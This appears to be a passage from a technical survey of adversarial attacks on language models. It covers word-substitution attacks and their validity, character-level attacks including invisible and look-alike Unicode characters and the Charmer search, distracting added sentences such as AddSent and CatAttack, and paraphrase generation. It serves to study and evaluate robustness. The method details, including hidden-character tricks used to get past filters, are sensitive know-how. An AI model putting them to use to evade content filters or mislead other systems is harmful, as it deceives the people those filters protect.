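| Morris and colleagues | Both full texts | Whether the meaning was the same | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | One highlighted swap | Whether the meaning was the same | 3.47 out of 7 |

Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning. They based this on ratings of individual word swaps, because nobody rated the complete edited texts. For TextFooler, 24% of the swaps scored above 5, the point for "somewhat agree". If each swap has an independent 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that every swap in an attack is acceptable is 5.8% for two swaps (0.24²) and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of swaps in real attacks, this chance was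 about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

The researchers acknowledge that swaps in the same text aren't independent, but argue that their estimate is still generous to the attacks because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. However, the rule is also strict, because a single doubtful swap invalidates the whole text, even if the word is minor.

### Meaning and the correct answer

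Two TextFooler edits reproduced by Morris and colleagues show why the questions give such different results. One changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The new text is hardly praise, so a classifier that switches to "negative" is arguably right. The other changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The meaning has shifted and no reviewer would write it, but most readers would probably still take it as positive, so the classifier is wrong to label it "negative".

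For a test of accuracy, whether a substitution changes the correct label matters more than whether it changes the text's exact meaning, because validity depends on the correct answer. Hauser and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that 96% to 99% of the failures were false. One of their two tasks was topic classification, where a sports report can lose its exact meaning and still be about sport.

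TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by 74.5 points, and the label studies give an estimate of how much of that drop consists of false failures. If 8% of the edited texts no longer had their original label, as Jin and colleagues' 92% agreement suggests, about 6 points are false failures. If the share is 18%, in line with Garg and Ramakrishnan's results, about 13 points are. Either way, most of the drop remains. These estimates are rough because Jin and colleagues' judges saw texts edited to fool a recurrent network instead of BERT, and because people also disagree about the labels of unedited reviews.

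Label agreement can still make an attack look better than it is, because with only two labels, someone who can't understand a text will guess correctly half the time. If people label every intelligible text correctly and guess on the rest, 92% agreement is compatible with 16% of the texts being unintelligible, and 82% agreement with 36%. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by letting annotators answer "cannot tell". They also asked separately about paraphrase quality and naturalness, and TextFooler did best overall among the attacks they compared. However, they limited it to seven changed words per text and judged it at milder levels of attack than Jin and colleagues did.

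Small changes of meaning are more likely to change the correct answer in entailment tasks than in film review classification. A sentence about a running kid with a red hat entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". In Li and colleagues' evaluation of BERT-Attack, human accuracy fell from 91% on original film reviews to 85% on altered ones, and from 90% to 70% on MultiNLI. The same word list can therefore produce mostly valid tests for one task and many invalid ones for another.

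Loosening an attack's limits on word substitutes can raise its success rate without finding more real failures. Zang and colleagues relaxed these limits in the genetic attack and tested it on BERT with short film reviews. The attack's success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful attacks that kept the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives valid successes on about 49% of texts before the change and 47% after.

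### Why the filters miss bad substitutes

Part of the problem is that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version with the version before it, not with the original, as Hauser and colleagues point out. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.878 allows an angle of up to 28.6 degrees between two sentence vectors. Two such steps can add up to 57.2 degrees, or a similarity of 0.54. When Hauser and colleagues kept the threshold but always compared with the original, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

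Morris and colleagues also raised the similarity thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, based on human judgments, and added a grammar checker. Attack success rates on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, while average ratings of how well meaning was preserved rose to about 4. The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it alone raised the success rate on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

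Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the fault to the lists of substitutes. PWWS pools the WordNet synonyms of every sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits the sense of "recommend", but the pool also includes "urge" and "advocate", which WordNet lists under another sense. Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 of PWWS's swaps on news stories and found that only about 20% matched the sense of the original word, while about 75% were synonyms of a different sense.

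Embeddings and BERT did worse by this measure. Of 30 candidates for a word, the embedding that TextFooler uses supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. BERT supplied 0.14 with the word visible and 0.08 with it hidden. These counts probably understate the number of usable substitutes, because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement and a program, not a person, assigned the word senses. They still show that a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding are usually not its synonyms.

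Similarity scores can't reliably filter out bad substitutes. Chiang and Lee found that sentences with antonyms swapped in scored about as high on the sentence encoder as sentences with true synonyms. In Hauser and colleagues' tests, BAE had the strictest sentence similarity threshold of the four attacks, 0.936, yet people gave its swaps the lowest average rating, 1.85 out of 7.

Even the stricter version of TextFooler lets through ungrammatical substitutions. Requiring high word similarity favours different forms of the same word, as when "Skip the film" becomes "Skip the films", and the grammar checker often misses the resulting errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, the checker reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. Some of the remaining successful attacks therefore rely on bad grammar, although a classifier still makes a mistake if a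 plural changes its prediction.

### Newer models and the value of a word-only suite

Much of the recent research on word substitution still concerns classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, which chooses words at random, finds substitutes with an embedding and combines them with a genetic search. Its designers report that it lowers the accuracy of well-known pre-trained models further than other leading attacks. This extends the results on BERT-like classifiers but doesn't show how often current general-purpose language models fail on valid synonym swaps. Brittlebench tests current models, but its word-level results mostly concern misspellings and spacing.

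Results may differ on newer models for two reasons, though neither shows that these models are robust to synonyms. First, all six of the older attacks use the classifier's confidence in each label, which a chat model that returns only an answer doesn't provide. Second, the attacks benefited from replacement words that were rare in the classifiers' training data for the task. In Hauser and colleagues' experiments on news topics, the median word that TextFooler removed had appeared 736 times in the training set, compared with 18 times for the median replacement. A model that answers from a prompt has no training set for the task, so this weakness may not carry over.

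A suite that contains only word-substitution attacks can overstate a model's robustness because it omits other attack families, or understate it by counting invalid texts as failures. Suppose a model answers 100 items correctly and a word attack appears to break 60 of them, leaving a score of 40%. If 15 of the 60 edited texts have a new correct answer, and no valid word swap breaks those items, the model withstands word substitution on 55 items. If typos, which the suite omits, break 25 of those 55, the model's robust accuracy against both families is 30%, and the reported 40% is too high. If typos break only 5, its robust accuracy is 50%, and the reported score is too low. Running more synonym attacks wouldn't show which is the case.

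## Character edits in Zéroe and Charmer

Zéroe and Charmer test the character edits that the six word-substitution attacks leave out. Zéroe (2020) is a catalogue of random character edits, and Charmer (2024) is an attack that searches for the few edits that harm the model's predictions most.

### Operations on characters

The examples below apply each operation to the words "perfect performance".

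| Operation | Example | Typical effect on tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert | perfuect performance | The word breaks into fragments |
| Delete | perfct performance | The word breaks into fragments |
| Swap | pefrect performance | The word breaks into fragments |
| Replace | perfecr performance | The word breaks into fragments |
| Split a word | per fect performance | One word becomes two |
| Join words | perfectperformance | The boundary between the words disappears |
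| Look-alike character | perfect, with a Cyrillic "е" | A rare or unknown token appears in the word |
| Invisible character | perfect, with a zero-width space after "per" | An extra token separates two fragments |
| Phonetic respelling | purfekt performance | Different fragments replace the word |

An insertion, deletion, swap or replacement leaves most of a word's letters intact, so a reader can usually guess the word from those letters and the surrounding sentence. A phonetic respelling changes more letters but keeps the sound. Look-alike and invisible characters require no guessing because the reader still sees the original word.

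The damage depends on how the tokenizer groups the altered characters. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B solved 3.2% of them, fewer than when they inserted two "A"s after each character. They found that the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the letters next to it. When they forced every character into its own token, inserting one "A" no longer did more damage than inserting two.

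### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters and many letters that look alike. Most fonts draw the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" identically, but a model receives different input for each. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that use four kinds of edit. They insert invisible characters, substitute look-alikes (homoglyphs), use control characters to display text in a different order from how it is stored, and add letters followed by a backspace, which hides the letter from the reader but leaves it in the stored text.

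An evolutionary search chose where to make these changes, using only the model's outputs. In one example, a classifier's toxicity score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Boucher and colleagues attacked eight open and commercial systems for tasks such as translation and toxicity detection. One injection significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them. Injections vary in size, though, since a look-alike changes one character and a reordering adds ten.

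These attacks don't change the text the reader sees, so they avoid most of the doubts about validity that affect synonym swaps. A suite that includes reordering attacks must specify that the displayed text determines the correct answer, because the stored text can differ from it. For example, an attacker can store "Send money to account 1234" with the digits as 4321 and add a control character that displays them in reverse. A system that translates the account number as 4321 matches the stored text but not the displayed text.

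Real attackers used invisible characters before researchers studied them as adversarial examples. *Fall of Giants* (2021), an earlier paper on zero-width characters, describes 2018 phishing messages that hid them inside malicious links to get past Microsoft Office 365's filters. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), invisible and look-alike characters also survived transmission by SMS and its successor RCS, and the messages looked the same on Android and iOS. Backspace attacks are harder to deliver because most programs leave deleted text out when a user copies a passage.

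A defender can strip invisible characters and map look-alikes to a standard letter before the model processes the text. Boucher and colleagues recommend this kind of cleaning but warn that some applications may not be able to use all of it. Persian spelling, for example, uses the zero-width non-joiner, one of the invisible characters in their attack. Testers can check whether the cleaning works with little effort, since TextAttack includes all four tricks as a ready-made attack.

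Models from 2025 differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when invisible characters are not cleaned from the input. Zhuo and colleagues added one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, 7.0% and 2.2% respectively. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and to 70.6% with three.

The rest of the prompt also affects accuracy. A long stretch of irrelevant background text did not lower Qwen3-30B's accuracy on its own, but combined with one invisible character after each visible one, it lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%. An instruction to remove the noise raised accuracy on the original problems from 57.5% to 72.8%.

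*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models read many look-alike characters as the intended ones. The researchers found exceptions by testing the models on candidates, such as variants of the digit 7, and keeping those that people could read but the models could not. A suite with a fixed list of look-alikes may miss those that still fool models.

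### Zéroe's catalogue

Eger and Benz (2020) argue in *From Hero to Zéroe* that character edits are more realistic than synonym attacks. Someone trying to get an abusive post past a filter can easily type an underscore inside a word, but finding a synonym that fools the filter requires access to its predictions or knowledge of how it works. They count nine attack modes in the abstract but list ten in the catalogue because they include, "for completeness", a full shuffle of each word's letters that they don't expect people to read easily.

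The parameter p controls severity and is set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The program visits the words of a text in random order and alters each with probability p, stopping early if the altered share reaches p. Some modes use p again within each chosen word. The visual mode, for example, replaces each letter of a chosen word with probability p, so it changes about 4% of all letters at the lowest setting (0.2 × 0.2) and about 64% at the highest (0.8 × 0.8). Truncation removes only one letter per chosen word at any setting, so the same p can change much more text in one mode than in another.

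Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa on entailment, part-of-speech tagging, and toxic comment detection. The table gives its accuracy on the first two tasks, along with their example of how each mode changes the word "attacks".

| Mode | "attacks" becomes | Entailment, p = 0.2 | Entailment, p = 0.8 | Part of speech, p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | attacks | 90.4% | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| Visual look-alikes | aṯtacķṣ | 53.1% | 34.4% | 22.4% |
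| Intruding symbols | at:ta:ck:s | 76.0% | 34.7% | 18.2% |
| Full shuffle | tstkaac | 70.4% | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Vowels removed | ttcks | 72.2% | 41.0% | 44.7% |
| Keyboard typos | attaxks | 76.9% | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Inner letters shuffled | aacttks | 67.7% | 51.6% | 68.0% |
| Typos from Wikipedia edits | attacs | 78.4% | 56.3% | 50.1% |
| Words joined | attacksare | 86.1% | 69.1% | Not tested |
| Last letter removed | attack | 79.8% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
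| Phonetic respelling | attaks | 87.4% | 82.8% | 89.0% |

Always choosing the most common label gives about 33% on entailment and 16% on parts of speech, so at the highest setting the visual and intruder modes left RoBERTa close to guessing. Even at the lowest setting, where the visual mode changed only about one letter in 25, it lowered the entailment score by 37 points. Eger and Benz attribute part of the damage from both modes to unknown characters. These characters also lengthen the token sequence, so the end of a text may exceed the model's input limit and be cut off. This is more likely with long comments than with the entailment task's short sentences.

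The ranking doesn't show which kind of edit does the most harm per change. Eger and Benz found that performance fell roughly in line with the number of characters changed, and they warn that the modes are not directly comparable. The phonetic mode looks harmless partly because it often changed nothing. Its program converts a word to sounds and back to letters, and many results were identical to the input or sounded too different to keep. A suite that includes phonetic respelling can therefore test very little of it.

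Eger and Benz cite earlier research on reading to support their claim that people can read the texts, but they did not test this on the texts themselves. For shuffled inner letters, they cite a study by Rayner and colleagues whose title ends "There is a cost". For removed vowels, they cite how people write text messages. But "boat", "boot" and "bait" all become "bt", and in an entailment item the difference may decide the answer. Without human accuracy at each setting, it is unclear whether some of RoBERTa's errors at p = 0.8 are on texts that people would also get wrong.

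Robustness to one kind of character edit doesn't guarantee robustness to another. After Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa on texts with intruding symbols, its part-of-speech tagging accuracy on such texts at p = 0.8 rose from 18.2% to 81.0%. On texts with shuffled inner letters, accuracy barely changed, from 68.0% to 69.2%, and on fully shuffled words it fell from 40.5% to 36.1%.

### How Charmer searches

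Zéroe chooses its edits at random, so finding the worst case requires a search. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2017, used gradients to guide this kind of search. A gradient shows how fast the model's loss, a measure of its error, changes as each part of the input changes. To estimate how much replacing one letter with another would raise the loss, HotFlip subtracts the old letter's gradient from the new letter's. If these are 0.2 and 0.9, the estimated rise is 0.7. One backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every possible replacement.

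HotFlip requires the model's weights. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also works only on models that take characters as input. In a model that takes tokens, no part of the input corresponds to a single letter. The paper's attack, Charmer, instead tries edits and checks the model's score for each possible answer.

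Charmer first adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so "Hello" has 11 positions, five letters and six gaps. Filling a gap inserts a character, emptying a letter's position deletes it, and putting a new character there replaces it. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. It tests every position by putting a space there, or by deleting the character if it is already a space, and records how much the loss rises.
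2. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss and tries every allowed character, as well as deletion, in each.
3. It keeps the single edit that raises the loss most and stops if the label has flipped.

The film-review dataset uses 55 different characters, and its sentences have about 214 positions on average. Trying all 56 possible edits at every position would take 214 × 56 = 11,984 queries. Charmer uses 214 queries to rank the positions and 20 × 56 = 1,120 to test edits at the top 20, for a total of 1,334. A fast version tests only the top position and uses 270 queries. Unlike DeepWordBug and TextBugger, Charmer ranks the positions again after each edit. It makes at most 10 edits, or 20 on news articles.

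In one film review, a single edit from "charming" to "%harming" changed BERT's label from positive to negative. BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from letters, so the model processes "harming" as a separate word. Most readers would probably still recognize "charming" from the rest of the sentence, "and often affecting journey".

### Charmer's results and transfer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with earlier attacks. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, with the average number of character edits in brackets. In QNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. RTE is a smaller entailment test. Llama 2 and Vicuna are chat models from 2023, and the versions tested here have 7 billion parameters.

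| Model and task | TextFooler | Charmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, film reviews | 95.2% (17.2) | 100% (1.5) |
| BERT, news topics | 79.0% (53.2) | 98.5% (3.7) |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 92.3% (9.8) | 100% (1.1) |
| BERT, QNLI | 80.6% (23.4) | 97.7% (1.9) |
| BERT, RTE | 79.6% (7.4) | 97.0% (1.6) |
| Llama 2, film reviews | 85.8% (20.9) | 95.5% (2.6) |
| Llama 2, QNLI | 64.0% (18.0) | 93.5% (2.4) |
| Llama 2, RTE | 86.4% (8.9) | 97.1% (1.7) |
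| Vicuna, QNLI | 51.3% (20.7) | 98.4% (2.0) |
| Vicuna, RTE | 78.5% (7.9) | 89.1% (1.6) |

Charmer succeeded against Vicuna on film reviews 91.9% of the time. The table omits the row for this test because the published TextFooler results for the same test match those for Llama 2 on QNLI in every measure, which suggests a copying error.

The paper claims a success rate above 95% on every benchmark it studied. This is true for BERT and RoBERTa, but three of the six results on chat models are lower, at 93.5%, 91.9% and 89.1%. All six used the fast version of the attack and a further shortcut that ranks only the positions inside the most important tokens. Without the shortcut, success against Llama 2 on QNLI rose to 96.8%.

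Unknown tokens don't explain Charmer's success rates. TextBugger put at least one unknown token into 17% to 50% of the sentences it attacked, depending on the task. Charmer uses only characters already present in the dataset, and it introduced no unknown tokens for BERT on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, QNLI, removing the characters that produced unknown tokens left its success rate unchanged at 97.7%.

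Charmer's adversarial texts transfer poorly to other models. The highest transfer rate was 55.5%, for entailment texts that had fooled BERT and were then tested on RoBERTa. On news topics, no combination of models exceeded 9.8%. TextFooler's texts transferred no better, so stored texts from either attack are a weak test of a new model.

### Spelling correction

Eger and Benz accept that a spelling checker, which would repair the text before the model reads it, could probably fix many of RoBERTa's errors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two defences of this kind on film reviews. The corrector by Pruthi and colleagues (2019) guesses the intended word and passes it to the classifier. The robust encoding by Jones and colleagues (2020) groups words with their likely misspellings and gives each group one code.

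The designers of both defences assumed that an attacker would not change the first letter of a word, change the last letter, edit words of fewer than four letters, edit the same word twice, or use characters other than lowercase English letters. Under all five restrictions, Charmer succeeded on only 0.96% of items against the robust encoding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then lifted one restriction at a time.

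| Restriction lifted | Success against corrector | Success against robust encoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| No change to first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| No change to last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| No word edited twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No short words | 74.6% | 0.96% |

The classifier with the robust encoding labelled 83.9% of unedited reviews correctly. With every restriction in place, the attack changed 0.96% of those correct labels, which lowered accuracy to 83.1%. Accuracy fell to 1.6% when the attacker could use other symbols. Lifting the limits on short words or repeated edits made little difference.

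Spaces cause particular trouble because the defences treat any text between two spaces as a word. When Charmer changed "charming" to "ch rming", the corrector produced "cold running". The robust encoding turned "asto nding" (originally "astounding") into "also nothing".

Restrictions on editing a word's first and last letters help readers recognise it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attacker can make one word unreadable if the sentence keeps its meaning. For a test of validity they are right, because a reader who can't decipher "ch rming" may still see that the review containing it is positive.

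The tests show that these two defences fail, but they don't rule out spelling correction in general. Even with no restrictions in place, the corrector stopped some attacks on QNLI, where Charmer succeeded 86.4% of the time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test a modern language model as the corrector. Such a model could use the whole sentence as context and might well restore "charming".

### Other scripts and models without tokenizers

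Most of this evidence is in English. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to tasks in several languages. At a typo rate of 70%, the Qwen models' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 40% to 27%, while at a rate of 10% their accuracy on entailment hardly changed. Because the typo rates differ, these results don't isolate the effect of the task, but the paper concludes that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification.

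The effect of character edits also depends on the script. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B was more robust to invisible characters in a Chinese translation of the mathematics problems than in the English version. They suggest this is because each Chinese character carries more information than an English letter. A suite therefore can't simply apply English noise rates to other languages. *TokSuite* adapts its noise to the writing system, for example by removing the spaces from Chinese written in Pinyin, the Latin-letter transcription.

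Models that read characters or bytes directly avoid broken tokens. Tao and colleagues trained one character-level model, CANINE, and three token-based models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its original score and the others kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words dropped instead, all four kept 85% to 90%. Tokenization therefore explains only part of the damage from character noise.

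*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found a similar gap between byte-level models and token-based Llama 3.2 models, whose accuracy dropped sharply under minor character noise. The byte-level models also did better on clean text, so robustness doesn't explain all of their lead.

Token-based models can partly repair the damage themselves. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) examined models that received every character as a separate token. In their early layers, the models combined each word's characters into an internal representation of the whole word. This helps explain why large models can still solve problems spelled out letter by letter.

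### What a word-substitution set would miss

TextFooler and Charmer both show that BERT is fragile on film reviews, so a suite with only word-level attacks would give a nearly accurate result there. It would be less accurate on other tasks. If Charmer breaks 93.5% of Llama 2's correct answers on QNLI and TextFooler breaks 64.0%, then at least 29.5% of those answers fail under Charmer but survive TextFooler. For BERT on news topics, the minimum is 19.5%. A word-only suite would count all of these items as robust.

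Word edits can also hide differences between models. When Tao and colleagues replaced words with random synonyms, the degradation curves of nine sentence-embedding models varied by only 3.3%, compared with 19.1% when they deleted random characters. A developer choosing among these models on synonym results would miss that some degrade much less on misspelt text. The edits were random and in English, so a guided synonym search might show larger differences.

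A word-only suite also can't evaluate a defence against misspelling, because synonyms contain no spelling errors to correct. Adding the robust encoding lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited film reviews from 92.4% to 83.9%. A word-only suite would reveal that drop in accuracy, but not that the encoding protects against restricted typos or that this protection collapses when an attacker inserts a space.

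## Added sentences and paraphrases

An attacker can also add a sentence to a text without changing its existing words, or reword the whole text while keeping its meaning. These edits test for different faults. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) call a model overly sensitive if it treats two texts with the same meaning as different, and overly stable if it treats two texts with different meanings as the same. Typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases test for oversensitivity. Jia and Liang's added sentences test for overstability, because they resemble an answer to the question without answering it.

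### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang attacked models that answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a few of its words. Their main attack, AddSent, builds a distracting sentence in four steps:

1. It changes what the question asks about, using antonyms for nouns and adjectives and nearby words in an embedding for names and numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
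2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the right one from a fixed list. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. The attack tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

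Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the right answer with the share of the right answer's words that the model gave. If the right answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "quarterback John Elway", these shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100. AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence.

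The table gives the average F1 of those four models under AddSent and three variants.

| Attack | Added text | Use of the model's responses | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, chosen at random | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Worst of up to five approved sentences | A few queries | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Up to thousands of queries | 46.1 |
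| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Up to thousands of queries | 6.7 |

Most of AddSent's damage requires no search, since a random approved sentence already lowers F1 by 32 points. AddAny does far more harm by changing one word at a time to whatever hurts the model most, but it produces gibberish that transfers poorly to other models. AddAny texts that cut one model's F1 to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent texts built against the same model cut its F1 to 27.3 and the others' to between 33 and 40, so stored AddSent texts make a more useful static test.

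People did much better. Their F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with one added sentence chosen at random. It fell to 79.5 under AddSent, but Jia and Liang attribute much of this drop to the scoring. AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of each item, and people make occasional mistakes on any version. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence.

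Training on such sentences gave little general protection. Jia and Liang retrained one model on automatically generated distractors, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the list of fake answers and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored only 39.2, and the original scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

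Later researchers made the distractors longer and more varied. But according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), no known reading comprehension dataset combined distractors with paraphrases. A suite from that period would therefore have tested for overstability or oversensitivity, but not both.

### Fixed phrases and inserted modifiers

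In an entailment task, an extra sentence can change the right answer. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by adding tautologies, which are always true. If one sentence follows from another, it still follows after adding "and true is true" to either of them.

The researchers attached the same phrase to every item, without any search. The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI for the model that did best on unedited items and the five others. Guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

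| Added text | Position | Best model | Other five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 74.2% | 63.5–73.7% |
| "and true is true" | End of second sentence | 47.2% | 50.0–58.3% |
| "and false is not true" | End of second sentence | 39.5% | 43.7–52.4% |
| "and true is true", five times | End of first sentence | 48.2% | 48.0–63.7% |

For all six models, the phrase with "not" lowered scores by 3 to 10 points more than the phrase without it. Naik and colleagues had expected this, because models often treat a negative word as a sign of contradiction. Human annotators agreed with the original label on 91% of items with the short phrase and 85% with the repeated one, which is about the normal level of agreement for this dataset.

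The model that scored best on unedited items scored worst on both edits to the second sentence. However, Naik and colleagues chose what to test by studying 100 of that model's errors from each half of the dataset. A suite built from one model's mistakes may be harder for that model than for other models.

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) inserts text inside a sentence instead of at the end. It uses grammar rules to find phrases that can take a modifier, then searches a generative model for modifiers that mislead the classifier. For example, it might change "most people" to "most people whom I interviewed". If the task is to decide whether two questions are paraphrases and they are, it adds the same modifier to both so that they still match.

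This attack reduced the accuracy of every model it targeted to well below chance. Two of those models had certified robustness to word substitution, using the interval-bound training of Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues. The certificates remained correct because they didn't cover insertion, but these models would have scored well on a suite of synonym swaps, which would have missed their weakness to inserted text.

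### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Added text can also mislead models that reason step by step. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) looked for sentences that would make a model fail when added to any mathematics problem. Searching against DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers searched against the cheaper DeepSeek V3 and then tested whether the sentences they found also worked on R1.

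In the CatAttack procedure, GPT-4o adds text before or after a problem and checks that the problem has not changed. DeepSeek V3 answers, and a third model compares its answer with the correct one. If V3 is right, GPT-4o tries again, up to 20 times. The researchers started with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong without any added text. CatAttack caused V3 to answer 574 of the remaining 1,618 incorrectly, or 35%. DeepSeek R1 also gave wrong answers to 114 of those 574 edited problems.

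Many of these successes were invalid. When the researchers checked the problems counted as successes, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. If these shares apply to all 114, about 55 were real failures. The automatic check on meaning had accepted many problems whose meaning had changed, even though its instructions forbade changing a word of the original.

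From the successful attacks, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that they could attach to any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

On 225 new problems, R1's error rate was 1.5% without added text and 4.5% when a failure with any of the three added sentences counted as an error. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

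The tripling partly reflects the number of tries. If a model independently failed 1.5% of the time on every run, it would fail at least once in three runs on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of problems, even with no added text. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so chance probably explains less than this calculation suggests. Tests of single sentences avoid this problem, and there the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the results follow the order of the list above, the cat sentence did not change R1's error rate, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. The error counts are also small, since 4.5% of 225 problems is about ten.

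The question about 175 differs from the other two because it suggests an answer. R1 originally answered 61 to one geometry problem. With the question attached, it reached a contradiction and settled on 175, partly because the problem had suggested that number. A suite that includes such hints tests both whether a model ignores irrelevant text and how easily a suggested answer changes its output.

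Added sentences can also make a model slower, which accuracy does not measure. R1's responses were more than twice as long as the originals in 16.2% of cases, and those of OpenAI's o1 model were in 9.9%.

### How attackers generate paraphrases

An attack that rewords a whole sentence needs a way to generate candidate paraphrases and a way to check that they keep the original meaning. These paraphrases usually come from translation, grammatical templates, replacement rules or language models.

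| Method | How it makes candidates | Check on meaning | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-trip translation | Translates the text into another language and back | Translation probability or human review | New sentence structures |
| SCPN | Rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template | Shared words and sentence similarity | Unusual structures and rewordings with few shared words |
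| SEARs | Turns successful paraphrases into find-and-replace rules | Translation probability, then human review | Changes that no short rule can describe |
| Language model | Follows an instruction to reword the text | Human review, if affordable | Careless wording and texts it refuses to process |

Round-trip translation is the simplest of these and supplies material for two of the others. Translating a sentence back may change some of its words but usually keeps its structure. In one film review, "frailty" came back as "weakness" and "ruthlessness" as "recklessness", while the rest of the sentence barely changed.

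SCPN, a syntactically controlled paraphrase network, paraphrases a sentence into a requested grammatical structure. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained it on more than 50 million pairs of sentences from round-trip translation through Czech. They used a parser to label each sentence's structure so that the network could learn to follow these requests.

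The user supplies only a template, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full grammatical tree, and a second writes a sentence to fit the tree. With the example template, the networks turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

Filters discard outputs that share too few words with the original or whose sentence vectors differ too much from the original's, but they don't catch every failure. For example, the question template turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

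Iyyer and colleagues compared SCPN with round-trip translation on an older recurrent network. They made ten paraphrases per text and counted the text as broken if any of them changed the network's answer from right to wrong. Validity is the share of successful attacks that crowdworkers judged to have kept the original label.

| Method | Film reviews broken | Validity | Entailment items broken | Validity |
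| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-trip translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.4% | 81.0% |
| SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 33.8% | 77.7% |

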